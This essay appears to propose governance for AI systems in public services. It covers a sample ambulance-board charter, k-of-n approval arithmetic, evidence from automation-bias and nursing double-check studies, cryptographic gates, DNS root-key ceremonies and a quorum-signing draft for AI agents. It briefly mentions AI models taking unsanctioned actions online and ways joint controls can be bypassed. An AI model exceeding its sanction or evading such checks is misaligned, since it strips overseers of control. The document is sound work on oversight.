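Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see when action is needed. The body therefore needs a right to logs, complaints and test results from both the operator and the supplier. Federal practice is only a partial guide. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that OMB had not clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit systems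 that process sensitive information. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OMB also tells agencies not to force suppliers to disclose model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. A city board could accept that limit, since performance figures by district are more useful to it and M-25-21 already suggests testing a closed system by sending it queries and examining the answers.

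The body also needs its own money. If it has to ask the ambulance service to pay for independent tests of the service's software, it probably won't order many.

All of this depends on the supplier, which the city can bind only by contract. OMB's rules for buying language models require agencies to make compliance material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a known breach. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, relying on reporting by DefenseScoop, describes templates that the Pentagon issued on 20 October 2026 to apply those rules to its own purchases. The templates cover "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", not safe stopping, but a city could use the same penalty to enforce a duty to obey a stop order, give notice of updates, or keep the previous version available.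 A supplier that builds on another company's model may also have to disclose the filters and hidden instructions it has added, which matters because a change to either can alter how the system behaves.

These terms are much easier to get before signing. For existing contracts, OMB asks agencies to add its requirements, where practicable, before they take up an option to extend. A city that has already bought its software may also have to wait until its contract is due for extension.

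### Who gets a seat

Operators and engineers know the system, and without them a board would struggle to question what the supplier told it. A dispatcher may notice that the software keeps routing vehicles over a bridge that floods, long before the problem appears in monthly averages. But operators and engineers often chose the system or work for someone who did. Seattle's medical director, for example, knew the dispatch prompts well but also praised them in the supplier's news release.

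An update that speeds up ambulances for most of a city but slows them in one district involves a political choice. Elected officials have a mandate to make such choices, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise argue that strategic trade-offs in a crisis require political, legal and ethical accountability. These are good reasons for politicians to set the standards the system must meet, but weaker reasons to give them a vote on each update. They may stop a useful system after one well-publicised death, or protect a bad one that they launched. A council member who sits on the board also can't credibly judge its decisions afterwards.

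Regulators have no stake in the project's success and can compare one city's results with another's. M-25-21 sets a weaker standard of independence, a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development. But a regulator with a vote may later have to investigate a system it helped to approve.

Residents bear the harm when these systems go wrong. M-25-21 gives them a channel for feedback and recommends methods such as hearings and usability tests, but officials decide what to do with the responses. A resident with a vote on the body can refuse to authorise a system, and someone whose accent the software might mishear has a strong reason to ask about bias. But one or two residents cannot speak for a whole city, and a volunteer facing several engineers may defer to them. The record of citizens' boards suggests that residents' influence depends heavily on the powers they are given as members.

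On balance, the body's voting members should be people who understand the system and people exposed to its failures. Elected officials and regulators are more useful outside the body, where they can appoint and remove its members and inspect its work. The drawback is that a council can then blame the body for an unpopular decision that the council was glad to avoid making.

### A charter for an ambulance board

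Suppose a city runs its own ambulances and buys software that chooses which ambulance to send to each call and by what route. A dispatcher confirms each choice. The charter below is an invented example, and its numbers are starting points.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A city ordinance binds the ambulance service and the 911 centre. The board cannot delay a stop that other law requires. |
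| System covered | The named routing software, its pilots, updates and successors, whether or not a dispatcher confirms its choices. |
| Voting members | City emergency manager (chair); 911 operations manager; an emergency physician from outside the ambulance service; an engineer from another city department; a resident of the district with the slowest ambulances. |
| Deputies | Each member has one named deputy with the same training. |
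| No vote | The state ambulance regulator observes. The supplier answers questions and leaves before the vote. |
| Appointment and removal | The council appoints members for three years and fills vacancies within 30 days. It removes a member only for misconduct, incapacity or repeated absence, with published reasons. |
| Conflicts | Nobody who chose or promoted the software, or has a financial tie to the supplier, may vote on it. |
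| Reserved to the board | Going live; new call types or districts; updates that change how the software ranks ambulances; the safe fallback; ratification of an emergency stop; restart. |
| Left to the operator | Overruling the software on any call; staffing; minor fixes; reducing its use; an emergency stop, within a time limit. |
| Quorum and approval | Three members must attend and three must approve. |
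| Information | Call logs, complaints and response times by district every month; serious incidents within 24 hours. |
| Money | A separate budget pays for an independent tester and two fallback drills a year. |
| Supplier contract | The supplier obeys stop orders, gives 30 days' notice of updates and keeps the previous version available for a year. Refusal is grounds for termination. |
| Accountability | The board publishes its votes and reports to the council twice a year. |

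Suppose the supplier offers an update that cuts the average response time across the city from nine minutes to eight and a half, but lengthens it in one hillside district from twelve minutes to fourteen. The operations manager cannot install it alone, because it changes how the software ranks ambulances. The independent tester reports response times by district, so the board can see the delay that the citywide average would have hidden. The board can refuse the update, or approve it only for the rest of the city if the software allows that. Under the contract, the old version keeps running while the supplier revises the update.

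The resident from the hillside can still lose the vote by four to one. The charter entitles that member to see the figures and publish a dissent, but the council doesn't have to act on it. A city could protect the district more firmly by requiring the resident's approval for any change that slows ambulances there, but then one person could block an update that might save more lives elsewhere. It may be better for the council to set a maximum response time for every district in the ordinance, so that the board has no power to relax it.

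## Joint authorisation: how many must agree

The invented ambulance board can restart its software only when three of its five members approve. Three is a majority, but a majority isn't always the right number. The right number depends on how quickly members answer, how often they are wrong, and whether they tend to be wrong together. Shared errors are the hardest of these to measure, and they can cancel most of the benefit of adding people.

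### From launch keys to the AI Act

Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may carry out a critical act alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) applies the rule to nuclear weapons, so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Equipment in American missile silos helps to enforce the rule. *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry from President and the Bomb, describes launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. American rules have also required both people to know the task well enough to notice a wrong step. The Air Force permits a breach when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security.

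Banks call the same idea dual control. One employee enters a large payment and another releases it, or two employees each know half of a vault's combination.

Doing nothing is usually safe with nuclear weapons and vaults, but not with many public services. A vault that stays shut for another hour is a nuisance, but if a control body does nothing about faulty dispatch software, ambulances keep going to the wrong places. The two-person rule suits actions that are dangerous to take and safe to postpone, such as issuing a public warning of an attack. In 2018 a single employee was able to send Hawaii's false missile alert.

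Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for only one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, an operator may not act on a match until at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the Act excludes these from remote biometric identification.

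The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so these exceptions could remove much of the rule's practical effect. Under the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person using the system. It can be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically, but such a log would show only that two people had clicked, not whether the second had looked at the face. Like the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses, this one doesn't apply until December 2027.

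No other high-risk use has a similar rule. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, calls Article 14(5) the only place where the Act prescribes a specific number of people. Critical infrastructure is a separate entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes two AI systems as high-risk, one that adjusts traffic lights and one that looks for anomalies in a power grid to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown. People must be able to oversee and halt both systems, but the Act doesn't specify how many.

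There is a reasonable case for the difference. A mistaken face match can lead to an innocent person's arrest, and a second look usually takes little time. But waiting for a second person before overriding traffic lights might cause a crash. This argument applies to stopping or overruling a system, and is much weaker for switching it back on.

### What each extra approval buys

A short calculation shows what a *k*-of-*n* rule does. Suppose each of *n* members can be reached with probability *p*, and that one member's availability tells you nothing about another's. The chance that a particular group of *i* members is available, and the rest are not, is *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(*n*, *i*) = *n*! / (*i*!(*n* − *i*)!) such groups. Adding up every case with at least *k* members available gives the binomial formula:

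P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

If each member of a five-person board answers the phone nine times in ten, the chance of reaching exactly three is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 7.3 per cent. The chance of reaching exactly four is 32.8 per cent, and all five 59.0 per cent. The chair can therefore gather at least three approvals 99.1 per cent of the time, but a rule requiring all five would fail about four times in ten.

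The same formula gives the chance that the board wrongly approves an action. Suppose each of the five members has a 5 per cent chance of approving an action that the board ought to refuse. If one approval is enough, the action passes 22.6 per cent of the time. If three are needed, it passes 0.12 per cent of the time, or about once in 860 cases.

This large improvement depends on the members making their mistakes independently. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single false display misleads all of them. The probability of a wrongful action is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or 2.1 per cent. That is about eighteen times higher than before, and nearly all of that risk comes from the display.

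Waiting time needs a different calculation. Suppose everyone eventually answers, and response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes. This means that someone who has already kept you waiting is no more likely to answer in the next minute than at the start. With five people to answer, the first reply takes 10/5 = 2 minutes on average. Four people are then left, so the second reply takes another 10/4 = 2.5 minutes, and the third another 10/3 ≈ 3.3 minutes. The third approval therefore arrives after 7.8 minutes on average, and the fifth after 22.8 minutes.

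| Approvals needed from five | Enough members reachable | Wrongful action passes | Wrongful action passes, with a 2% risk of a shared false display | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 24.2% | 2.0 min |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.5 min |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 2.1% | 7.8 min |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2.0% | 12.8 min |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 22.8 min |

The inputs are invented, so a real board should use its own, but the pattern is fairly general. Requiring three approvals instead of one removes most of the risk from individual mistakes. Going from three to five nearly triples the wait and, once a shared fault is possible, removes almost no further risk.

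Average times also don't show how often approval is slow. The chance that one member has answered within five minutes is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. By the binomial formula, a first approval arrives within five minutes 92 per cent of the time, but a third does so only 31 per cent of the time. An operator with minutes to act, as Texas's grid controllers had in February 2021, could not rely on a 3-of-5 vote.

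All the members can also become unreachable at once, for example in a storm, which is when the board is most likely to be needed. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a storm takes down the phone network, the chance of gathering three members drops from 99.1 to 97.2 per cent.

Software can use cryptographic keys to stop a machine from acting unless at least *k* members authorise it, but it cannot ensure that each member decides independently.

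### Stopping and restarting

Choosing *k*, the number who must agree, means balancing the risks of blocking a justified action, allowing a wrongful one and delaying the decision. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar problem in committees, asking how many members should have to approve a project when each sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. Their answer depends on how serious each kind of error is, which is rarely the same for stopping a system as for restarting it.

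A member who can be reached may still not agree. Suppose each member is reachable nine times in ten and, once reached, recognises a justified proposal eight times in ten. The chance of getting that member's approval is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At least three of five members then approve a justified stop 86 per cent of the time, so about one in seven doesn't happen.

The table shows the average loss per proposal, with mistakes weighted by severity. We assume that half of all proposals are justified. For a stop, we assume that leaving a dangerous system on is twenty times as bad as halting a sound one, because the service has a good fallback. For a restart, we assume that switching on a system that is still faulty is twenty times as bad as keeping a repaired one off. The less serious mistake counts as a loss of 1, and we ignore delay.

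| Approvals needed from five | Average loss when deciding on a stop | Average loss when deciding on a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.13** | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.38 | **0.08** |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 8.07 | 0.40 |

The same five people, with the same chances of error, should require one approval to stop the system and three to restart it. Counting delay would strengthen the case for requiring only one approval to stop, since harm continues while members wait for each other. The 2 per cent risk of a shared false display raises the losses but doesn't change either choice.

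This arithmetic is the reason for letting the ambulance operator make an emergency stop alone while reserving restart for the board. Article 14(5) is similarly lopsided. Two people must confirm a face match before the operator acts on it, but the Act doesn't require a second person's agreement to disregard one.

The argument for a one-person stop fails when stopping is the more dangerous mistake. If wrongly halting a system is twenty times as bad as wrongly leaving it on, the two columns of the table swap, and a stop needs three approvals. This may be true of a chemical process that releases gas when it halts abruptly, or of any service whose fallback has been planned but isn't in place. If the two mistakes are equally bad, two approvals are best. A control body shouldn't adopt a one-person stop until it has tested the fallback, because the argument assumes that a wrongful stop does little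 harm.

Cutting off electricity is a harder case, because it does serious harm but can't wait. Raising *k* makes approval too slow, and lowering it makes approval too easy. The members would have to agree beforehand on the conditions for a cut-off and leave the decision on the day to the control room.

Sabotage is another exception, because a one-approval stop lets any member shut down a public service. One answer is to let any member restrict the system, for example by taking it off the most serious emergency calls, but require two members to halt it completely. Restarts can be urgent too. If extra call-takers are exhausted and the queue is growing, requiring three approvals to restart may lead to deaths while members look for a phone signal.

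Ratification can also undo the asymmetry by accident. Suppose one manager orders an emergency stop, and under the charter it lapses unless three members confirm it. On the figures above, 14 per cent of justified stops would lapse, some because members disagreed and some because nobody could reach them. Failing to reply would have the same effect as voting to switch the system back on. A charter could avoid this by keeping the stop in force until enough members have answered, with a time limit to prevent a manager from exploiting their absence.

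### Does a second person catch the mistake?

The reasoning so far assumes that members judge separately and share, at worst, one bad display. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested something close to this assumption by asking whether crews are better than individuals at resisting *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other information.

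Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the experiment, in which 144 students used a computer flight simulation, 48 of them alone and 96 in crews of two. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. In a crew, the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems.

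Overall, crews and individuals missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

The participants were students, and an experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit. A co-pilot with no arithmetic to do might also have caught more errors. But the distraction makes the study more relevant to a control body, whose members will often have full-time jobs and other papers to read. Skitka notes that a parallel study with real pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, although it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

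Another experiment in the report suggests how shared software can produce shared mistakes. Eighty students did the same kind of task individually, half of them with the automated aid. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid was still useful overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A control body therefore has good reason to want an automated dashboard, but its members will probably miss many of the same events when the dashboard fails to report them.

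A second person can also make the first less careful, because people tend to put in less effort when others share the task. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. Skitka recounts an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

### Evidence from hospital wards

Hospitals have used joint checks for decades. The evidence from them doesn't involve AI, but there is more of it and it is closer to real work. In 2016 observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently, without hearing the first nurse's answer. Nurses did this for 36 doses, or 1 per cent. For another 92.5 per cent, one nurse told the other something about what to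 expect, such as the name of the drug.

Where policy required a double check, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with one and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors. They defined errors broadly, including departures from hospital procedure, so most of the errors were not near-disasters. Each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which the researchers estimated cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year.

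The study shows that a written requirement for independent checks may have almost no effect on what busy people do. It can't show that independent checks fail, because the nurses hardly ever did them. A review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, similarly warns that a completed entry in the record doesn't mean the second nurse actively checked. The same problem could affect the logged verifications that the AI Act's recital accepts.

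A randomised trial in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested independent double checking. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 simulations with planted errors, with either one nurse checking or both checking separately. Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of errors and independent double checks caught 77.7 per cent.

That improvement is about half what the binomial formula predicts. If a single check misses 33.7 per cent of errors, two independent checks should both miss 11.4 per cent (0.337²). In the trial, the pairs missed 22.3 per cent, so the second check caught about a third of the errors the first one missed.

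Experience accounted for most of the benefit. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent, close to the 86.5 per cent that the formula gives for unrelated checks. Among less experienced nurses it fell from 73.0 to 67.0 per cent, though the change was not significant. Those nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, apparently because they relied on the second. Likewise, if a resident or a newly appointed deputy on a board assumes that the engineers will notice any problem, fewer members may be judging the decision than the charter lists.

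Earlier trials and reviews had mixed results. In a simulation, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that double checks increased detection, but most pairs still missed the planted errors. Seven of 21 pairs caught them, compared with two of 22 in the single-check group. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of thirteen studies, found insufficient evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 14 errors in which two nurses checked the wrong step together and failed to see that it was wrong. These shared errors resemble the false-display case more closely than separate lapses by two nurses would.

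### When more protection makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against redundancy in a 2004 paper, arguing that more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. His argument is theoretical and rests on three mechanisms. In *common-mode error*, a single fault defeats the whole system, including its backups. *Social shirking*, like loafing, occurs when people do less because they expect others to do the work. *Overcompensation* occurs when people take bigger risks because they feel better protected. For example, an operator might install updates faster, expecting the board to catch anything dangerous.

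Each added guard is also someone who might help a thief. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one would is 4.9 per cent with five guards and 9.6 per cent with ten. The same calculation applies to people who can each stop a system alone, and joint authorisation partly addresses this risk.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with growing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation shows that the mechanism can work as described, but not how often it does. Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn points out that the arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan acknowledged this.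 I think the same applies to control bodies. The nursing trial found a gain from a second check, and Sagan's argument doesn't show that giving one person sole control of the switch would be safer.

Research on supervising AI hasn't yet settled the question for teams. Gaube and colleagues list whether overseers work individually or as a team among the things an organisation has to decide, but their framework doesn't compare the two. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination did worse where the AI was better than the person. Those studies paired people with AI and provide little evidence on whether three supervisors would do better than one, so anyone choosing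 *k* for an AI system today has to extrapolate from studies of students and nurses.

### Getting separate judgements

Giving members separate sources of evidence directly addresses the problem of a shared false display. On the ambulance board, the operations manager might use the supplier's dashboard, the outside physician hospital arrival times, and the resident complaints. As a rule, no single source should inform *k* or more members. If three people on a 3-of-5 board rely on the same dashboard, a fault in it can mislead enough members to authorise an action.

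Suppose instead that two members use one source, two use another and the fifth uses a third, and that each source has its own 2 per cent chance of being false. The probability of a wrongful action falls from 2.1 to about 0.8 per cent, even though three sources can now be wrong. This calculation assumes that members rely on their own sources, but the students in Skitka's experiment often followed the aid despite having accurate gauges in front of them. Members probably need to state what their own source shows before they vote, so that they have to look at it.

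Voting before discussion addresses the habit seen in Sydney, where one nurse's remark shaped what the other looked for. Each member would record a vote and a reason before hearing the others. The 2026 nursing trial gives this some support, since experienced nurses did much better with two separate checks than with one. But the trial didn't compare separate checks with the usual kind, in which nurses talk to each other, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from not talking. Discussion after the vote is still useful, provided the record keeps the first votes, because a member may know something that changes everyone's mind.

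Training has helped less. In Skitka's research, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Explaining automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. A board trained this way might question bad recommendations more often but still overlook problems that no alarm had reported.

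Making people accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots in simulated flights that they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may simply have been more conscientious, so the result is better evidence for choosing members carefully than for requiring another signature.

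It also helps to ask for joint approval rarely. In Sydney, for medicines that didn't require a double check, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses when nurses chose to do one and 37 when they didn't. They may have chosen easier cases or been more attentive that day, but the result fits the idea that people check better when they see a reason to. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or hospital deaths when mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines were removed. Members of a control body that votes on every minor software fix may learn to approve without reading.

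A board could also replace the invented figures in these calculations with its own by giving members short written cases, some containing a planted fault, and recording their votes before they talk. Joint mistakes are hard to measure this way. If two members each err independently in 5 per cent of cases, both will be wrong in only one case in 400, so two full drills a year would reveal almost nothing. Working through a few dozen past incidents would at least show whether the same members keep missing the same faults.

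## Making machines obey a joint decision

The hypothetical ambulance board's charter requires three approvals for a restart, but an engineer with the administrator's password could restart the software alone. The board would find out afterwards, if at all. Staff also let written rules lapse without meaning any harm, as the Sydney nurses did with independent checks.

The alternative is to build the rule into the equipment, so the software cannot start until it has received three approvals. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a related point in an NCSC statement in August 2026, after AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. He warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough.

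Enforcing a joint decision by technical means takes a *gate*, a program or device that stands between the people giving orders and the machine carrying them out. The gate has to hold the only credential that can start the software. If the supplier's support staff keep a second working login, they can start the software without a joint decision, however good the gate's cryptography is. Finding and closing these other ways in is probably most of the work.

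### From proposal to action

Suppose the board wants to restart its routing software after a stop. Someone first writes out the exact action: "Start version 4.2 in districts 1 to 6, but not district 7, between 6 a.m. and noon on 12 March. Order 118." An order to "restart when ready" would let the operator pick the version and the districts, and each board member might have a different restart in mind.

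A computer then reduces the text to a *hash*, a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing a single digit of the order produces a completely different hash. Each member reads the order on a personal device and signs the hash with a *private key*, a secret number that stays on the device. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

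The gate checks that every signature is genuine and belongs to this order, that the signers are different people on the current list of members, that there are at least three of them, and that the order has not expired. If any check fails, the gate does nothing. If they all pass, it carries out the order once and crosses off number 118.

Striking off the number prevents anyone from reusing an order. Say the software restarts at seven, and at nine a dispatcher stops it again because it is sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. The three signatures on the restart order are still genuine, and the order is valid until noon. If the gate accepted it twice, anyone with a copy could send it again and restart the software.

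Finally, the gate records the order, the signatures, any refusals and the result. The result needs its own entry because the signatures show only that members approved a restart in six districts, and the software may not have started in exactly those six.

The weak point is the screen on which members read an order, because nobody can read a hash and members rely on their devices to show the text that produced it. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page on which its staff approved transfers. Several people signed, as the exchange's rules required, and every signature was genuine. The theft did not involve AI, but the same attack would work on a control body whose members all read orders on the operator's website. A separate device that works out the order's text and hash for itself makes the attack much harder.

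### Splitting a key

When equipment accepts only one key, members can still control it jointly by splitting the key among themselves using *secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines can pass through one point.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Real keys have dozens of digits or more. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

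*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*

The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Member 1 receives *f*(1) = 10. Member 2 receives 2, the remainder from *f*(2) = 13, and member 3 receives 5, the remainder from *f*(3) = 16. The secret is *f*(0), which nobody receives.

Members 1 and 2 can recover the secret by finding the slope. Between their points the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from member 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Members 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so twice the slope is 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is again 3, and the secret is again 7.

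Member 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 10 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities, which are all equally likely. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, member 1 would know that the secret was below 10. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which three points determine, and a *k*-of-*n* rule uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

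A split key is vulnerable when members use it, because they have to combine their shares on a computer that then holds the whole key. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it from then on without the members.

A *threshold signature* avoids this, because the members combine partial signatures instead of shares. On the line above, the secret is 2 × *f*(1) − *f*(2) = 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. In a toy scheme where signing a message means multiplying it by the key, the signature on the message 4 is 7 × 4 = 28, or 6. Member 1 computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, or 3, and member 2 computes −2 × 4 = −8, also 3. These parts add up to the correct signature, 6, without anyone assembling the key. An onlooker could recover each share here by division, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is impractical to reverse. Members can also create the key jointly,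 so that no one knows it even at the start.

In many threshold signature schemes, the finished signature looks the same whichever members took part. A court could see that enough key shares were used, but not whose. For a control body, separate signatures with names attached are therefore usually better where the equipment can accept them.

### The internet's root key

The most complete working example of joint control over a machine protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. This arrangement predates current AI systems, and no one appears to have applied it to one.

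Someone who can alter DNS replies can send a bank's customers to a fake website. Digital signatures let computers detect this, and the chain of signatures ends at a single key, the root key signing key. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes this key as the system's only trust anchor. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key.

ICANN keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven *trusted community representatives*, volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three must take part before a device will sign. The smart cards that activate the devices are kept in deposit boxes inside a safe at each site. The representatives hold the keys to the boxes, but only ICANN's staff can open the safe, so neither group can sign without the other. They normally meet four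 times a year and follow a written script, and ICANN publishes a recording. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) calls the representatives a "secret group", although anyone can watch them at work.

An ordinary ceremony signs the working keys that the DNS will need for about three months. If the group could not meet before those signatures expired, computers that check them would start to reject DNS replies. Deadlock would therefore interrupt service, whereas on the ambulance board it leaves the software unchanged.

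In February 2020 a faulty safe lock in California delayed a ceremony by several days. Then the pandemic kept the representatives at home, and for a time they could attend ceremonies only remotely. For the April ceremony, some representatives posted their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The group signed enough material for nine months so that it could put off the next meeting.

The improvisation kept the DNS working, but it gave the staff everything they needed to use the key. The representatives could see what the staff did and object, but they could no longer physically prevent it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the representatives had moved from control to oversight. ICANN did this openly, which makes it a better precedent than most emergency exceptions.

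Replacing the key is harder than using it, because computers all over the world have to accept the new one. ICANN made a replacement in 2023 but retired it when the hardware that held it lost support, according to Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. It made another in 2024. The new key was published on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the planned switch, according to *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page from IANA, the ICANN department that manages the root. In a press release, ICANN (2026) said both keys stayed valid in the meantime to give network operators time to adapt. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the DNS servers that report their status had accepted the new key.

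The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's newsletter article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated complaints in user forums. One administrator reported that servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could not look up signed addresses and that e-mail had got stuck. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

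The ceremonies are good evidence that a group of outsiders can guard a key for many years, but they provide much less evidence about whether such a group would make good decisions. The representatives check that staff follow a script for an operation that everyone agreed on months earlier, whereas a board restarting dispatch software has to decide whether a repair has worked.

### A proposal for AI agents

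*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) applies joint signing to agentic AI. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. This is one individual's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed and which has no standing as a standard. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops software for the scheme. The version of 6 September 2026 expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

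Under EP-QUORUM, an agent about to do something irreversible, such as moving a large sum, would need signatures from several people on a list fixed beforehand. The gate makes much the same checks as the ambulance board's. It also rejects approval from whoever proposed the action, and two signatures from one device enrolled under two names. A member can sign a refusal, which nobody can later turn into an approval.

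By default, every signature must come within fifteen minutes of the first. If members take ten minutes to reply on average, as in the earlier calculation, a 3-of-5 board would miss that deadline about once in 27 attempts, which would be only a nuisance for a restart.

The gate treats anything doubtful as a refusal. This is right for a payment, but in an emergency stop a single damaged signature would leave a faulty system running. A control body could use such a gate for restarts and major updates but would need a simpler route for stops. It could also reverse the default, so that the system halts unless someone approves keeping it running. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, OpenAI has a rule like this for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

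Schrock acknowledges that a valid set of signatures does not show that anyone understood the instruction, and that it does not prevent members from colluding. In earlier versions, Schrock claimed the scheme could prove that approvers had signed in a set sequence, but withdrew the claim after finding that someone could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. In the new version, each person signs a hash of the previous person's completed signature, which can't exist until that person has signed. The new method has no formal proof yet, and the three programs that check it come from the same team.

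Schrock's draft recommends showing each approver in a high-value sequence what the earlier ones decided, because a dishonest operator might show different members different information. But members who see a colleague's approval may rely on it, as the less experienced nurses in the 2026 hospital trial seemed to rely on a second checker. The board could instead show every member the same order and evidence, and hide the votes until all have signed.

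The proposal to record how long each member had the order open is more useful. An approval two seconds after opening the order suggests that the member did not read it, which a log of signatures alone would not show. But the operator's own system normally supplies these times, so Schrock advises treating them as sceptically as anything else the operator reports about itself.

### Lost keys and emergency access

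A 3-of-5 board that loses three keys can never restart the system, so it should replace each lost key immediately. With separate signatures, the board does this by deleting the old key from the members' list and adding a new one. Anyone who can edit the list could add three invented members and approve anything, so changes to it should need at least as many approvals as a restart. The operator should not be able to alter the gate's copy of the list.

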